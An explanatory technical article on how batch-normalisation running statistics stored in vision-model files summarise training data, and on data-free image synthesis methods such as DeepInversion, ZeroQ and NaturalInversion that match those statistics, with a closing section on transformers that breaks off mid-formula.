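# Batch-normalisation and stored layer-input statistics as a source of information about training data in vision models

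## Batch normalisation and the statistics a trained network keeps

Batch normalisation is a neural network layer that rescales the numbers passing through it to keep them in a steady range. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced it to speed up training, and it became a standard part of convolutional networks, the family of image models that came before vision transformers. During training, the layer maintains a running mean and variance of its inputs, which the software saves in the same file as the rest of the model. These values summarise how the network responded to its training images, so anyone who receives the file also receives some information about those images, even if the owner has deleted or withheld them. Researchers have used this information to synthesise pictures that resemble the training set, which raises the question of whether it also exposes single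 images or the people in them.

### What the layer computes

An image enters a convolutional network as a grid of pixels. The first layer slides a set of small filters over the grid, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. These numbers, called activations, are large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and small elsewhere. Later layers apply filters to the channels of earlier ones, so their channels respond to larger and more complicated patterns. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), has 64 channels of 112 × 112 activations after its first layer and 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 near its end.

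Training proceeds in small groups of images, or batches. He and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,281,167 labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, and took 256 images at a time. For each channel, the batch-normalisation layer pools the activations from every image in the batch and every position in the grid, and computes their mean μ and variance σ². These are the batch statistics. The layer then transforms each activation x in two steps:

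x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The first step gives each channel mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a worked example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it does this to four channels with means between −0.165 and 0.165 and standard deviations between 0.911 and 1.037. The second step applies a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learns separately for each channel. If γ equals the old standard deviation and β equals the old mean, this step restores the original activations. Ioffe and Szegedy added it so that normalising would not restrict what the network can represent.

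The pooling discards a lot of information. With 32 images in a batch, the first layer of ResNet-50 reduces 401,408 activations per channel to a mean and a variance, and the last stage reduces 1,568. These two numbers don't show which picture produced a strong response or where in the picture it occurred. Very different sets of activations can also have the same mean and variance. For example, the values 0, 0, 2, 2 have mean 1 and variance 1, as do −0.41, 1, 1, 2.41 (rounded to two decimals).

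A layer's stored statistics describe how strongly each feature responded and how much the response varied, but not which features occurred together. Ioffe and Szegedy considered a fuller normalisation that would also remove correlations between channels, but rejected it because it required too much computation. It would have needed a covariance matrix for each layer, which for 2,048 channels has about 2.1 million distinct entries, compared with 2,048 means and 2,048 variances. The statistics of deeper channels capture some of the missing relations indirectly, because those channels respond to combinations of earlier ones.

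### Learned values and running values

The saved file holds four numbers for each channel. Two of them, γ and β, are learned parameters, which gradient descent, the procedure that trains the filters, adjusts to reduce the network's errors. The other two, the running mean and running variance, are closer to measurements. Wu and Johnson (2021) point out in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* that gradient descent neither uses nor updates them. They change because images pass through the layer.

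In *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of the running statistics from that of the learned parameters. They trained a classifier for ten ImageNet classes entirely on computer-generated pictures, then passed real, unlabelled photographs through it, updating the running statistics but keeping every learned parameter fixed. Accuracy on real test images rose from 70.6% to 76.4%. The original running statistics evidently reflected properties of the generated pictures that did not hold for photographs.

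The update itself is one line of arithmetic. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, part of a widely used deep-learning library, it is:

new running value = (1 − momentum) × old running value + momentum × batch value

The default momentum is 0.1. (Wu and Johnson write the rule with the weights the other way round, so their 0.9 is PyTorch's 0.1.) The running mean starts at 0 and the running variance at 1. Here is one channel over three batches, with invented batch values:

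| Batch | Batch mean | Running mean | Batch variance | Running variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 5.0 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.552 | 3.0 | 1.803 |

The plain average of the three batch means is 2.0. The running mean is still far below it because the starting value of 0 retains 72.9% of the weight. The third batch has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09 and the first 0.081. Every later step multiplies these weights by 0.9, so after k further steps a batch that entered with a weight of 0.1 has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ. Once training has run for a while, the starting value has negligible weight, the latest 22 batches hold 90% of the weight and the latest 44 hold 99%.

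For a network that trains on ImageNet in batches of 256, those 44 batches contain 11,264 images, less than 1% of the training set. A full pass through the data takes about 5,000 steps. If the network last processed an image 200 steps before the end of training, that image's batch has a direct weight of less than one part in ten billion. The image still has an indirect influence because it helped shape the filters, which determine the activations that later images produce.

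*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the image-synthesis method DeepInversion, describes batch-normalisation layers as storing "the history of previously seen data". This is only loosely true, because the saved values come from a recent sample. If the training software shuffles the images, though, that sample is also random, so its mean and variance should be near those of the whole set.

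Wu and Johnson compared a network's accuracy using its running statistics with its accuracy using statistics recomputed while the network was held fixed. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 8,192 images per step, spread over 256 processors that each normalised their own 32. Thirty epochs (full passes through the data) into a run of 100, the running statistics lagged well behind the changing network. Validation error was 52.8% with the running statistics and about 39.4% with the recomputed ones. By the end of training, the two figures were 24.0% and 23.7%. The recomputation needed only 1,000 to 10,000 images.

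That last number is relevant to disclosure. If a few thousand random images are enough to settle the values for practical purposes, the choice of images cannot matter much, and adding or removing one should barely change the result. An image's influence depends on batch size. An image in the last batch contributes at most 0.04% of the weight in the running mean when the batch holds 256 images, compared with 5% when it holds two.

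### Training mode and inference mode

In training mode, a batch-normalisation layer normalises with the batch statistics and updates its running statistics. In inference mode, it normalises with the running statistics and leaves them unchanged.

The second state exists because a finished model often has no batch to work with, as when someone submits a single photograph to be labelled. Even if a server grouped requests together, normalising over the group would make each photograph's label depend on the others in it. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output to depend only on the input, which requires a fixed mean and variance, so the saved model needs the running statistics. If these are missing or wrong, the filters receive activations on a different scale from the one they were trained on. In the Keras guide *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, fchollet (2020) warns that letting these statistics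 update while adapting a model to a new dataset can "suddenly destroy what the model has learned".

A saved model does not have to contain running statistics. PyTorch has a setting that turns off tracking, so the layer uses batch statistics in both training and inference and has no running values to save. A developer can also merge the layer's four numbers (γ, β, the running mean and the running variance) after training. They are all constants in inference mode, so the layer reduces to y = ax + b, where a = γ / √(running variance + ε) and b = β − a × running mean. The original four values cannot be recovered from a and b alone. By default, however, PyTorch's layer stores all four separately under plain names, so anyone who has the file can read them directly.

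### The size of the record

ResNet-50 applies batch normalisation after every convolution, so the number of running statistics follows from the channel widths that He and colleagues list. The first layer has 64 channels, and the four stages that follow have 1,152, 3,072, 9,216 and 9,216. The four extra convolutions on the shortcut paths, in the version that uses them, add 3,840. The total is 26,560 channels, each with two running values, or 53,120 values. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) reports 53,100 learned scales and shifts in the same network, to the nearest hundred. This agrees with the count above, since each channel also has one scale and one shift. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million learned parameters in total.

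At four bytes per number, the running statistics take up about 212 kilobytes. Besnier and colleagues put ImageNet at roughly 150 gigabytes, some 700,000 times as much. The network stores about one running value for every 24 training images. A single colour image at ResNet-50's input resolution of 224 × 224 has 150,528 pixel values, nearly three times the number of running values in the network.

The stored values take up 212 kilobytes, which is too small for a copy of the training set but more than enough for a compressed photograph of that resolution. Size is therefore a weak reason to doubt that they contain a handful of particular images. Averaging is a better reason, though it also has limits. One channel's mean and variance give little information, but 26,560 such pairs, at every depth of the network, rule out a great many candidate sets of images, and DeepInversion depends on this.

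### Layer normalisation

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. They normally use layer normalisation, which has almost the same formula as batch normalisation but, according to PyTorch's *LayerNorm* documentation, computes the mean and variance over the entries of the input itself. In a vision transformer, that usually means one token at a time. For example, a token with the entries 1, 3, 5 and 7 has mean 4 and variance 5, and becomes roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before the learned scale and shift. The layer does not keep this mean and variance after normalising the token.

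Layer normalisation does not use the other images in the batch, so it can process a single image and works the same way in training and in use. It therefore needs no running statistics, and the saved file contains only the learned scale and shift and the transformer's other weights. Those weights depend on the training data, but they include no measured means and variances for a synthetic image to match. Anyone who wants these values for a transformer has to compute them from real images and store them.

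### Three kinds of disclosure

Suppose a hospital publishes a network it trained on chest X-rays. An outsider might learn from it that most of the X-rays came from one make of scanner, that a certain patient's X-ray was among them, or what that patient's X-ray looks like. These are separate disclosures that require different evidence and different access.

The scanner used is a fact about the training images as a group. Running statistics also describe the group, because they are computed across many images. The same is true of synthetic images that match those statistics, however lifelike, because a picture can resemble the hospital's X-rays in general without showing any actual patient. Reading the running statistics requires the model file. DeepInversion-style synthesis also requires the full weights, because it passes each trial image through the network and calculates how changes to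 the pixels would alter the layer-input statistics. Someone who can only submit images and see the outputs cannot directly inspect the statistics or the weights.

Membership inference means finding out whether a given example, such as a patient's X-ray, was in the training set. The person asking already has the image and learns only a yes or a no, but that answer can do harm if everyone in the training set had the same disease, because a yes would reveal the diagnosis. The usual signal, described in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026), is that trained models often have a lower loss, meaning a smaller error, on images from their training set than on new ones. The test needs only the model's outputs, provided they include the probability of the correct label. A system can therefore leak membership even when its running statistics are inaccessible,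 so a successful membership test against a network with batch normalisation is not by itself evidence about those statistics.

Reconstruction means recovering a training image without having had access to it. It is the hardest of the three to establish. A recovered chest X-ray must match one training image more closely than it matches similar X-rays that the hospital never used, so a plausible image is not enough. Someone with only the finished model must work from running statistics that average over thousands of images. In federated learning, by contrast, several participants train a model together by sending updates to a server while keeping their images to themselves. Gradient inversion is an attempt to rebuild images from those updates. If participants also send running statistics, the server can recover the statistics of a single batch from two successive values. That batch may be small,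 and if it contains only one image, its statistics describe that image alone.

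## Synthesising images from batch-normalisation statistics

Researchers first turned to the running statistics because they needed a substitute for missing training data. In knowledge distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a finished one (the teacher), usually to obtain a smaller model with similar accuracy. Both networks need images as input. The teacher's training set would be the natural choice, but it may be unavailable or too large to send. Data-free distillation uses synthetic images instead, often made by model inversion, in which a program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the teacher responds as it would to training data.

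### Two precursors

Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, suggested that whoever trains a network could publish a summary of its activations with it. They passed the training set through a trained teacher network and recorded the means and covariances of its activations. To rebuild a dataset, they used these statistics to sample target activations, then adjusted noise images until the teacher's activations came close to the targets.

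Lopes and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a student about half the size of its teacher. After training on real digits, the student classified 95.70% of test digits correctly. Training on images rebuilt from records of the top layer alone gave 68.75%, which Lopes and colleagues attributed to the many different inputs that produce the same top-layer activations. Using records from every layer raised accuracy to 76.38%, and using more detailed records, which kept compressed versions of whole activation patterns, raised it to 91.24%. Covariances were again impractical for larger convolutional networks. The method also required whoever trained the teacher to provide these records, since an ordinary model file doesn't contain them.

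DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented in 2015, synthesises images using only the network. It adjusts an image until the network assigns it to a chosen class, with a mild penalty on implausible pixel patterns and no constraint on the intermediate layers. Yin and colleagues observed that the results lack the statistics of natural images and are easy to identify as unnatural. This is to be expected, because a classifier trained to separate dogs from other things in photographs can also give a high "dog" score to many patterns that no camera would record.

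### One optimisation step

DeepInversion keeps DeepDream's procedure and adds the running statistics as targets for the intermediate layers. These statistics are cruder than the records of Lopes and colleagues because they include no covariances, but they are already stored in the model.

Suppose the teacher classifies CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships. The program creates a batch of 256 noise images, with each pixel value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gives each image x̂ a target label y. It then passes the batch through the teacher, whose weights and running statistics stay fixed. During this pass, it computes the mean μₗ(x̂) and variance σₗ²(x̂) of every channel that enters batch-normalisation layer l, and records the probability that the teacher assigns to each image's target label.

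The program then adds up several penalties. The first is the class loss, for which a common choice is cross-entropy:

L(x̂, y) = −log p(y | x̂)

If the teacher gives the target label "dog" a probability of 10%, this loss is 2.30. At 90% it is 0.11.

Next comes the image prior, which DeepDream also uses:

R(x̂) = α₁ TV(x̂) + α₂ ‖x̂‖₂

The symbol ‖ ‖₂ means the square root of the sum of squares. TV (total variation) measures the difference between the image and copies of itself shifted by one pixel horizontally, vertically and along both diagonals, so it penalises speckle. The second term penalises extreme pixel values.

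The new part is the statistic-matching loss. With mₗ and vₗ for the running means and running variances of layer l, it is:

F(x̂) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x̂) − mₗ‖₂ + Σₗ ‖σₗ²(x̂) − vₗ‖₂

For example, a layer might have two channels with running means 0.5 and −0.2, while the synthetic batch has means 0.2 and 0.2. The differences are −0.3 and 0.4, so the layer contributes 0.5 to the first sum. Yin and colleagues define the ideal targets as the expected statistics over the whole training set and estimate them with the running statistics.

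The total to minimise is:

L(x̂, y) + α₁ TV(x̂) + α₂ ‖x̂‖₂ + α₃ F(x̂)

Ordinary training would now adjust the filters. Here the program works out how the total would change with each pixel value and moves the pixels in the direction that lowers it:

x̂ ← x̂ − η × ∂(total)/∂x̂

Yin and colleagues used Adam, a variant of this rule that adapts the step size for each pixel, with η = 0.05. They ran 2,000 updates for each CIFAR-10 batch.

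The definitions of mean and variance determine how the statistic-matching loss changes activations. In a channel with N activations, raising one activation a by a small amount δ raises the mean μ by δ/N and the variance by about 2(a − μ)δ/N. If the channel's mean is too low, the loss pushes all its activations up equally. If its variance is too low, the loss pushes activations above the mean up and those below it down. The pixel gradients combine thousands of these adjustments from every channel at every depth.

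Only the batch as a whole has to match the running statistics, so an image with unusually strong responses can balance another with weak ones.

### What each term contributes

Yin and colleagues measured the contribution of each term by training students on the resulting images and testing them on real photographs. These are the results for a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%:

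| Terms used in synthesis | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class loss alone | 13.6% |
| Class loss and image prior (DeepDream) | 30.0% |
| The same with statistic matching (DeepInversion) | 91.4% |
| The same with competition (Adaptive DeepInversion) | 93.3% |
| Teacher, trained on real images | 95.4% |

Statistic matching added 61 percentage points, far more than anything else in the table. It added 44 to 48 points with VGG-11 teachers, which have a different convolutional design.

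The adaptive version is meant to make the images more varied. It trains the student during synthesis and adds a penalty when student and teacher agree about an image:

C(x̂) = 1 − JS(p_T, p_S)

JS(p_T, p_S) = ½ [KL(p_T ‖ M) + KL(p_S ‖ M)], where M = ½ (p_T + p_S)

Here p_T and p_S are the class probabilities from the teacher and the student, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty is highest when the two networks give identical probabilities, because JS is then zero. This pushes new images towards cases that the teacher classifies easily and the student does not. The gain was modest for ResNet-34 but reached 6.6 points when both networks were VGG-11.

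Yin and colleagues also tested how exact the target statistics have to be. They replaced the running statistics of a VGG-11 teacher with means and variances computed from random training images. DeepInversion then produced a student with 61.8% accuracy using statistics from one image, 80.9% from 10, 83.6% from 100 and 84.5% from 1,000, compared with 84.4% using the running statistics. A hundred random images therefore provide nearly everything in the running statistics that helps a student. This useful information must be common to most samples of the training set, so it is much more likely to describe the distribution than to record particular images.

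The claim to use no data may need qualifying. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ came from a grid search on student accuracy. If that accuracy was measured on real labelled images, someone who held only the model could not have repeated the search.

### ImageNet

Yin and colleagues then inverted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose images are 49 times larger than CIFAR-10's. The resulting pictures show recognisable objects in suitable settings, such as a catamaran on water or a balloon among clouds. Yin and colleagues checked whether the pictures merely exploited quirks of one network by having four other ImageNet classifiers label them. The proportion labelled with the intended class ranged from 80.1% for VGG-11 to 94.4% for ResNet-18, compared with 6.7% to 28.0% for DeepDream images. All of these classifiers were trained on the same dataset, so the test shows that the pictures contain features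 that ImageNet classifiers share, but it does not compare the pictures with any photograph in ImageNet.

The Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. DeepInversion scored 60.6 and DeepDream 6.2, while BigGAN, a generator trained on the real photographs, scored 178.0. The class loss already rewards confident labels, which gives DeepInversion some advantage on this measure.

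The distillation experiment trained a new ResNet-50 on 140,000 images synthesised from a ResNet-50 with 77.3% accuracy. The new network reached 73.8% without any real images, in a 250-epoch run that also blended pairs of images (mixup). A simpler 90-epoch run reached 68.0%. On the same 90-epoch schedule, a student trained on 215,000 real ImageNet photographs reached 76.1%, and one trained on 127,000 photographs from MS COCO, a separate collection of everyday scenes, reached 72.3%.

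The COCO student did better than the DeepInversion student, although its images were not made to resemble ImageNet. High student accuracy is therefore weak evidence that synthetic images look like the training data. In their survey *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call synthetic samples "data impressions" if they look similar to the original images, and "alternative data" if they can replace those images in distillation, whether or not they look similar.

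Synthesising 215,000 images took 2,800 hours on V100 graphics processors, or about 47 seconds per image. A faster method reduced this to 260 hours by running 2,000 steps at half the width and height, enlarging the result and running 1,000 more steps at full size.

### Synthesis without class labels

DeepInversion uses the class loss and the statistics together, so it is hard to tell how much the statistics could contribute alone. At about the same time, two other groups synthesised images without using labels. Their aim was quantisation, which shrinks a network by storing its numbers with fewer bits.

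A quantised layer with k bits and a range from a to b can represent only 2ᵏ values, spaced (b − a)/(2ᵏ − 1) apart. Four bits over a range from 0 to 30 give steps of 2, which is coarse if most activations lie below 6. A range from 0 to 6 gives steps of 0.4 but cuts off values above 6. Engineers normally choose the range by passing some training images through the network and looking at the activations.

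Cai, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *ZeroQ*, replaced those images with synthetic ones that minimise

Σᵢ (‖μᵢ(x) − mᵢ‖₂² + ‖σᵢ(x) − sᵢ‖₂²)

where sᵢ is the running standard deviation, the square root of the running variance. The sum also includes the pixels themselves, with target mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is no class loss and no image prior. The method needed only 32 images, and making them for a ResNet-50 took three seconds on eight V100s.

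Cai and colleagues also used these images to measure how much the network's output changes when they quantise one layer at a time, so that they could keep more bits in sensitive layers. They ran the whole procedure with three sources of images, reducing weights to an average of four bits. MobileNetV2, a compact network with 73.03% accuracy before quantisation, reached 66.73% with noise, 68.83% with matched images and 69.06% with real training images. Matching closed 90% of the gap between noise and real data. For ResNet-50 the three results were 75.44%, 75.80% and 75.95%, so even noise was only about half a point worse than real images. The procedure also worked on an object detector, for which a class loss would not have a single class label per image to use.

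These results show that the statistics alone are enough to reproduce the typical size and spread of activations. This is an easy test to pass, because the method matches those same quantities.

Haroush, Hubara and colleagues (2019), in *The Knowledge Within*, set a harder task. They reduced a CIFAR-10 network's weights to two bits, which left its accuracy at about 19%, and then retrained it on synthetic images with the original network as teacher. They also compared matching with and without class labels, measuring the mismatch as a divergence between Gaussian distributions. With 50 images per class, the results were:

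| Images used for retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 70.0% |
| Class score and smoothness only | 79.6% |
| Statistic matching only | 88.5% |
| Statistic matching and class score | 88.2% |
| Real training images | 90.3% |

Labels added nothing here once the statistics matched. The result was similar for an ImageNet ResNet-18 with four-bit weights, which reached 67.98% accuracy with matching alone and 68.06% with labels. However, the retrained network started from a damaged copy of the teacher rather than from random weights, so it had less to learn than Yin and colleagues' students.

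Haroush and colleagues also tracked each objective while optimising the other. When they optimised only the class score and smoothness, the statistics first moved towards their targets and then far away from them. When they optimised only the statistics, without an image prior, the images still became smoother, so per-channel means and variances evidently constrain local image structure.

### What matching leaves open

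The loss can reach zero for a batch that differs greatly from the training data. Imagine a layer with two channels, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to the colour orange, and two sets of four pictures:

| First set | Stripes | Orange | Second set | Stripes | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2 | Zebra | 2 | 0 |
| Tiger | 2 | 2 | Zebra | 2 | 0 |
| Snowfield | 0 | 0 | Pumpkin | 0 | 2 |
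| Snowfield | 0 | 0 | Pumpkin | 0 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 1 | 1 | **Mean** | 1 | 1 |
| **Variance** | 1 | 1 | **Variance** | 1 | 1 |

Both sets match the same running statistics exactly, although no kind of picture appears in both. They differ in the covariance between the channels, which is +1 in the first set and −1 in the second.

A deeper layer can resolve this ambiguity. A filter that adds the two channels outputs 4, 4, 0, 0 for the first set and 2, 2, 2, 2 for the second. Both outputs have a mean of 2, but their variances are 4 and 0. A deep network has many such filters, which helps explain why matching works as well as it does. But an ambiguity is removed only if the network learned a filter for the relevant combination, and training mainly favours filters that help to tell the classes apart.

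Recent evidence also indicates that the deep layers matter most. In *Beyond Statistical Priors*, He, Chu and colleagues (2026) synthesised images by matching the statistics of one block of layers at a time, then trained a student on each set. Matching only the deepest block worked almost as well as matching all of them, while matching a shallow block hardly improved on no matching. They also computed the means and variances of individual images in a ResNet-34. These statistics overlapped between classes in the shallow blocks but formed distinct clusters in the deep ones.

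Pooling over a batch creates a second ambiguity, because the stored variance combines differences between images with differences between positions inside an image. A batch of near-copies can therefore match the stored variance if each copy has enough internal contrast. For example, if images have two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, a set of one all-black image and one all-white image has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. So does a set of two identical images that each have one black pixel and one white pixel.

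Yin and colleagues also assume that activations follow a normal distribution, which a mean and a variance describe completely. Many channels probably don't follow one. For example, a channel might output 10 for a rare object found in 1% of images and 0 for everything else, giving a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99. A synthetic batch in which half the activations are about −0.9 and half about 1.1 has the same mean and variance, yet none of its images contain the rare object. Unusual content is therefore among the first things that matching these statistics can lose.

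The running statistics pool all classes, so they do not record which features belong to dogs and which to ships. That information has to come from the class loss and the network's weights. Pooling also makes the targets slightly wrong for small batches. A batch of 84 ImageNet pictures covers at most 84 of the 1,000 classes, but the loss pulls its statistics towards those of all 1,000, which even 84 real photographs would not match exactly.

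Haroush and colleagues provide a case with real datasets. They measured how far various image collections deviated from the running statistics of a CIFAR-10 network, setting the deviation of CIFAR-10's own training images at 1.0. CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 different classes, also scored 1.0. House numbers scored 7.9 and random noise 21.7. The statistics therefore separated small photographs of objects from pictures of digits but could not separate the real training set from one with other classes. (Equal scores do not mean that the two sets have identical statistics, only that both fit equally well on average.)

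### Repeated backgrounds and missing variety

Given these ambiguities, several weaknesses of DeepInversion are to be expected. Yin and colleagues report that their images have similar colours and backgrounds, with plain green for grass and plain blue for ocean. They offer two possible reasons: a trained classifier keeps the features that identify an object and simplifies the rest, and all their images start from the same type of noise. The first reason fits the argument about filters, since a network with few filters for backgrounds has few statistics that describe backgrounds.

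DeepInversion also had mixed results in continual learning, where a network must learn new classes without forgetting old ones. Its synthetic images can replace real images of the old classes. When the researchers added 200 bird species to an ImageNet ResNet-18, average accuracy on the old and new datasets was 67.6% with synthetic images, 69.1% with real images of the old classes, and 47.6% with LwF.MC, an earlier method that uses no old images. But when they split a single dataset into groups of classes and added one group at a time, DeepInversion did no better than LwF.MC and sometimes slightly worse. They suspect that the synthetic images work less well when old and new classes are similar. Pooled statistics would produce this weakness, since they contain little about the fine differences between similar classes, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

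*NaturalInversion* (Kim, Park et al., 2022) measured the lack of variety directly. It compared 50,000 synthetic images with CIFAR-10 using precision, which estimates how many synthetic images fall within the range of the real ones, and recall, which estimates how much of the real range the synthetic images cover. It also reported the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the two sets' features in a separate network and is lower for closer matches.

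| Source of images | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 197.3 | 0.600 | 0.003 |
| NaturalInversion | 76.0 | 0.680 | 0.279 |
| WGAN-GP, a generator trained on real images | 29.3 | 0.704 | 0.435 |

DeepInversion's images had a recall of 0.003, so they covered almost none of the variety in CIFAR-10, even though more than half of them fell within the range of the real images.

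Kim, Park and colleagues attribute the low variety of DeepInversion's images to the difficulty of optimising raw pixels and to the averaging in the running statistics, which discards what is specific to single images. Their method trains a small generator network to produce the pixels, with a new generator for each batch. It also combines the teacher's responses to a draft image at several depths, adds the result to the image, and learns a scale for each colour channel. In an ablation on CIFAR-100, a single generator for all batches had a recall (a measure of variety) of 0.012, about the same as DeepInversion, and a student trained on its images reached only 20.0% accuracy. With a new generator for each batch, recall rose to 0.153 and accuracy to 56.7%. The complete method reached 0.296 and 60.6%.

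NaturalInversion produces more lifelike images than DeepInversion, but it uses the same class loss, image prior and statistic-matching loss, and no further information about the training set. Many different batches nearly match the same statistics, and the choice of generator affects which of them the optimisation reaches. A more lifelike image therefore does not mean that the running statistics contained more detail.

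### Quality and cost in 2026

For small images, data-free distillation from convolutional networks now works about as well as distillation can be expected to. He, Chu and colleagues compared their method, UniDFKD, with earlier methods, which they reran using the same ResNet-34 teachers and ResNet-18 students. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
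|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 89.7% | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| NAYER | 95.2% | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| UniDFKD | 95.3% | 77.4% | 83.1% |
| Student trained on real images | 95.2% | 77.1% | 84.7% |

Part of this progress comes from information outside the teacher. NAYER gives its generator a language model's embeddings of text descriptions of the classes. UniDFKD uses 200 captions per class, written by the language model DeepSeek-V4, and also assumes that objects tend to appear near the centre of a picture. Neither uses real images during synthesis, but both add knowledge of what a dog or a ship is like, so their results do not measure what the running statistics disclose.

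Full ImageNet remains harder. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, trained a generator with the statistic-matching loss and varied the spatial frequencies in its features so that it would not rely on a few of them. Their ResNet-50 student reached 69.3% with a teacher at 75.5%. They list DeepInversion at 68.0%, which matches Yin and colleagues' 90-epoch run. The longer run from 2019, which used a somewhat better teacher, had already reached 73.8%, so progress at this scale has been slower than it might appear from a table of methods.

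Recent methods optimise images for the student, and the same study shows that such images can be useful without being realistic. With a VGG-11 teacher on CIFAR-10, Lyu and colleagues' student reached 92.7%, slightly above its teacher's 92.3%. The synthetic images had an FID of 288, compared with 318 and 348 for two competing methods. These values are worse than the 197 that Kim, Park and colleagues measured for DeepInversion, although different set-ups make FID hard to compare across papers. Lyu and colleagues describe some mid-training images of the weaker classes as abstract noise.

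Quantisation has improved more clearly. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, ZeroQ retained 84.7% accuracy with four-bit weights and activations but 29.3% with three bits. Their own method retained 93.2% with four bits and 89.2% with three. The survey *Zero-shot Quantization* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods by how they generate data.

Running time and memory use have fallen less than accuracy has risen. Lyu and colleagues report that their method needs 22.5 hours and 5.7 gigabytes of memory for a full CIFAR-10 distillation on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 31.2 hours and 12.1 gigabytes for DeepInversion. Anyone with the model file and one rented A100 can therefore run either method within a day or two, at least for images of this size.

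## Synthesising images from transformers that store no statistics

On a vision transformer, DeepInversion has no running statistics to match, so only the class loss and the image prior remain, and the method becomes the same as DeepDream. In their UniDFKD study, He, Chu and colleagues ran this reduced version on ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and trained a smaller one, ViT-T, on the resulting images. The table compares it with the full method on a convolutional network:

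| Dataset | ResNet-34 teacher, with statistics | ViT-S teacher, without statistics | ViT-T trained on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 53.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 14.5% | 73.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 56.0% | 3.6% | 83.2% |

The two teachers differ in architecture as well as in stored statistics, so the gap does not measure the effect of the statistics alone. Part of it comes from how DeepInversion searches for images, since CMI, which uses a generator and rewards variety, reached 84.2%, 42.4% and 23.6% with the same ViT-S and no statistics.

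### Plug-In Inversion

*Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the image prior with augmentations, random changes to the picture before each pass through the network. A picture of a volcano should still look like a volcano after a small shift or a change of colour. The augmentations therefore remove the advantage of patterns that raise the class score only in one exact position or colour.

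To make a 224 × 224 picture, the program starts with a 28 × 28 square of noise and works through seven stages. In each stage it enlarges the picture, adds a border of fresh noise and runs 400 optimisation steps. The first stage enlarges the square to 42 × 42 and pads it to 56 × 56, and the last goes from 210 × 210 to 224 × 224. This keeps the main object near the centre and settles its overall shape before its details. At every step, the program also shifts the picture slightly and makes up to 32 copies with different colours:

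ColorShift(x) = σx − μ

For each colour channel, it draws μ between −1 and 1 and σ between 0.37 and 2.72. It then averages the class loss over the copies and adjusts the pixels.

Ghiasi and colleagues tuned these settings on a ResNet-50 and used them unchanged on dozens of other networks. From ViT-B/32, a larger transformer with 32-pixel patches, they made one picture for each ImageNet class and had a range of other classifiers label them. On average, the classifiers gave 77.0% of the pictures the intended label, compared with 35.2% for DeepDream. The Inception Score was 28.2, against 2.7 for DeepDream. Results were mixed for ResMLP, which has neither convolutions nor attention. The classifiers gave DeepDream's pictures the intended label slightly more often (51.3% against 49.2%).

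The pictures have clear shapes but unnatural colours. When Ghiasi and colleagues used them as the starting point for DeepInversion on a ResNet-50, the colours and textures became more natural and the shapes mostly survived. The class loss alone can evidently produce recognisable shapes. The more natural colours may have come from the running statistics, DeepInversion's image prior or both, since this experiment did not separate them.

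### Patch similarity

A vision transformer usually splits a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each patch as a token. The self-attention layers update every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. *Patch Similarity Aware Data-Free Quantization for Vision Transformers* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports that the outputs of these layers vary more between patches for photographs than for noise. In a photograph of a dog on grass, for example, the dog patches give outputs that are similar to one another and different from those of the grass patches, a division that noise lacks.

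Their method, PSAQ-ViT, turns this difference into a loss. For each pair of patches in a layer, it computes the cosine similarity of their outputs uᵢ and uⱼ:

Γ(uᵢ, uⱼ) = (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

It then fits a smooth density f to all the similarities and computes its entropy, which measures how spread out they are:

H = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

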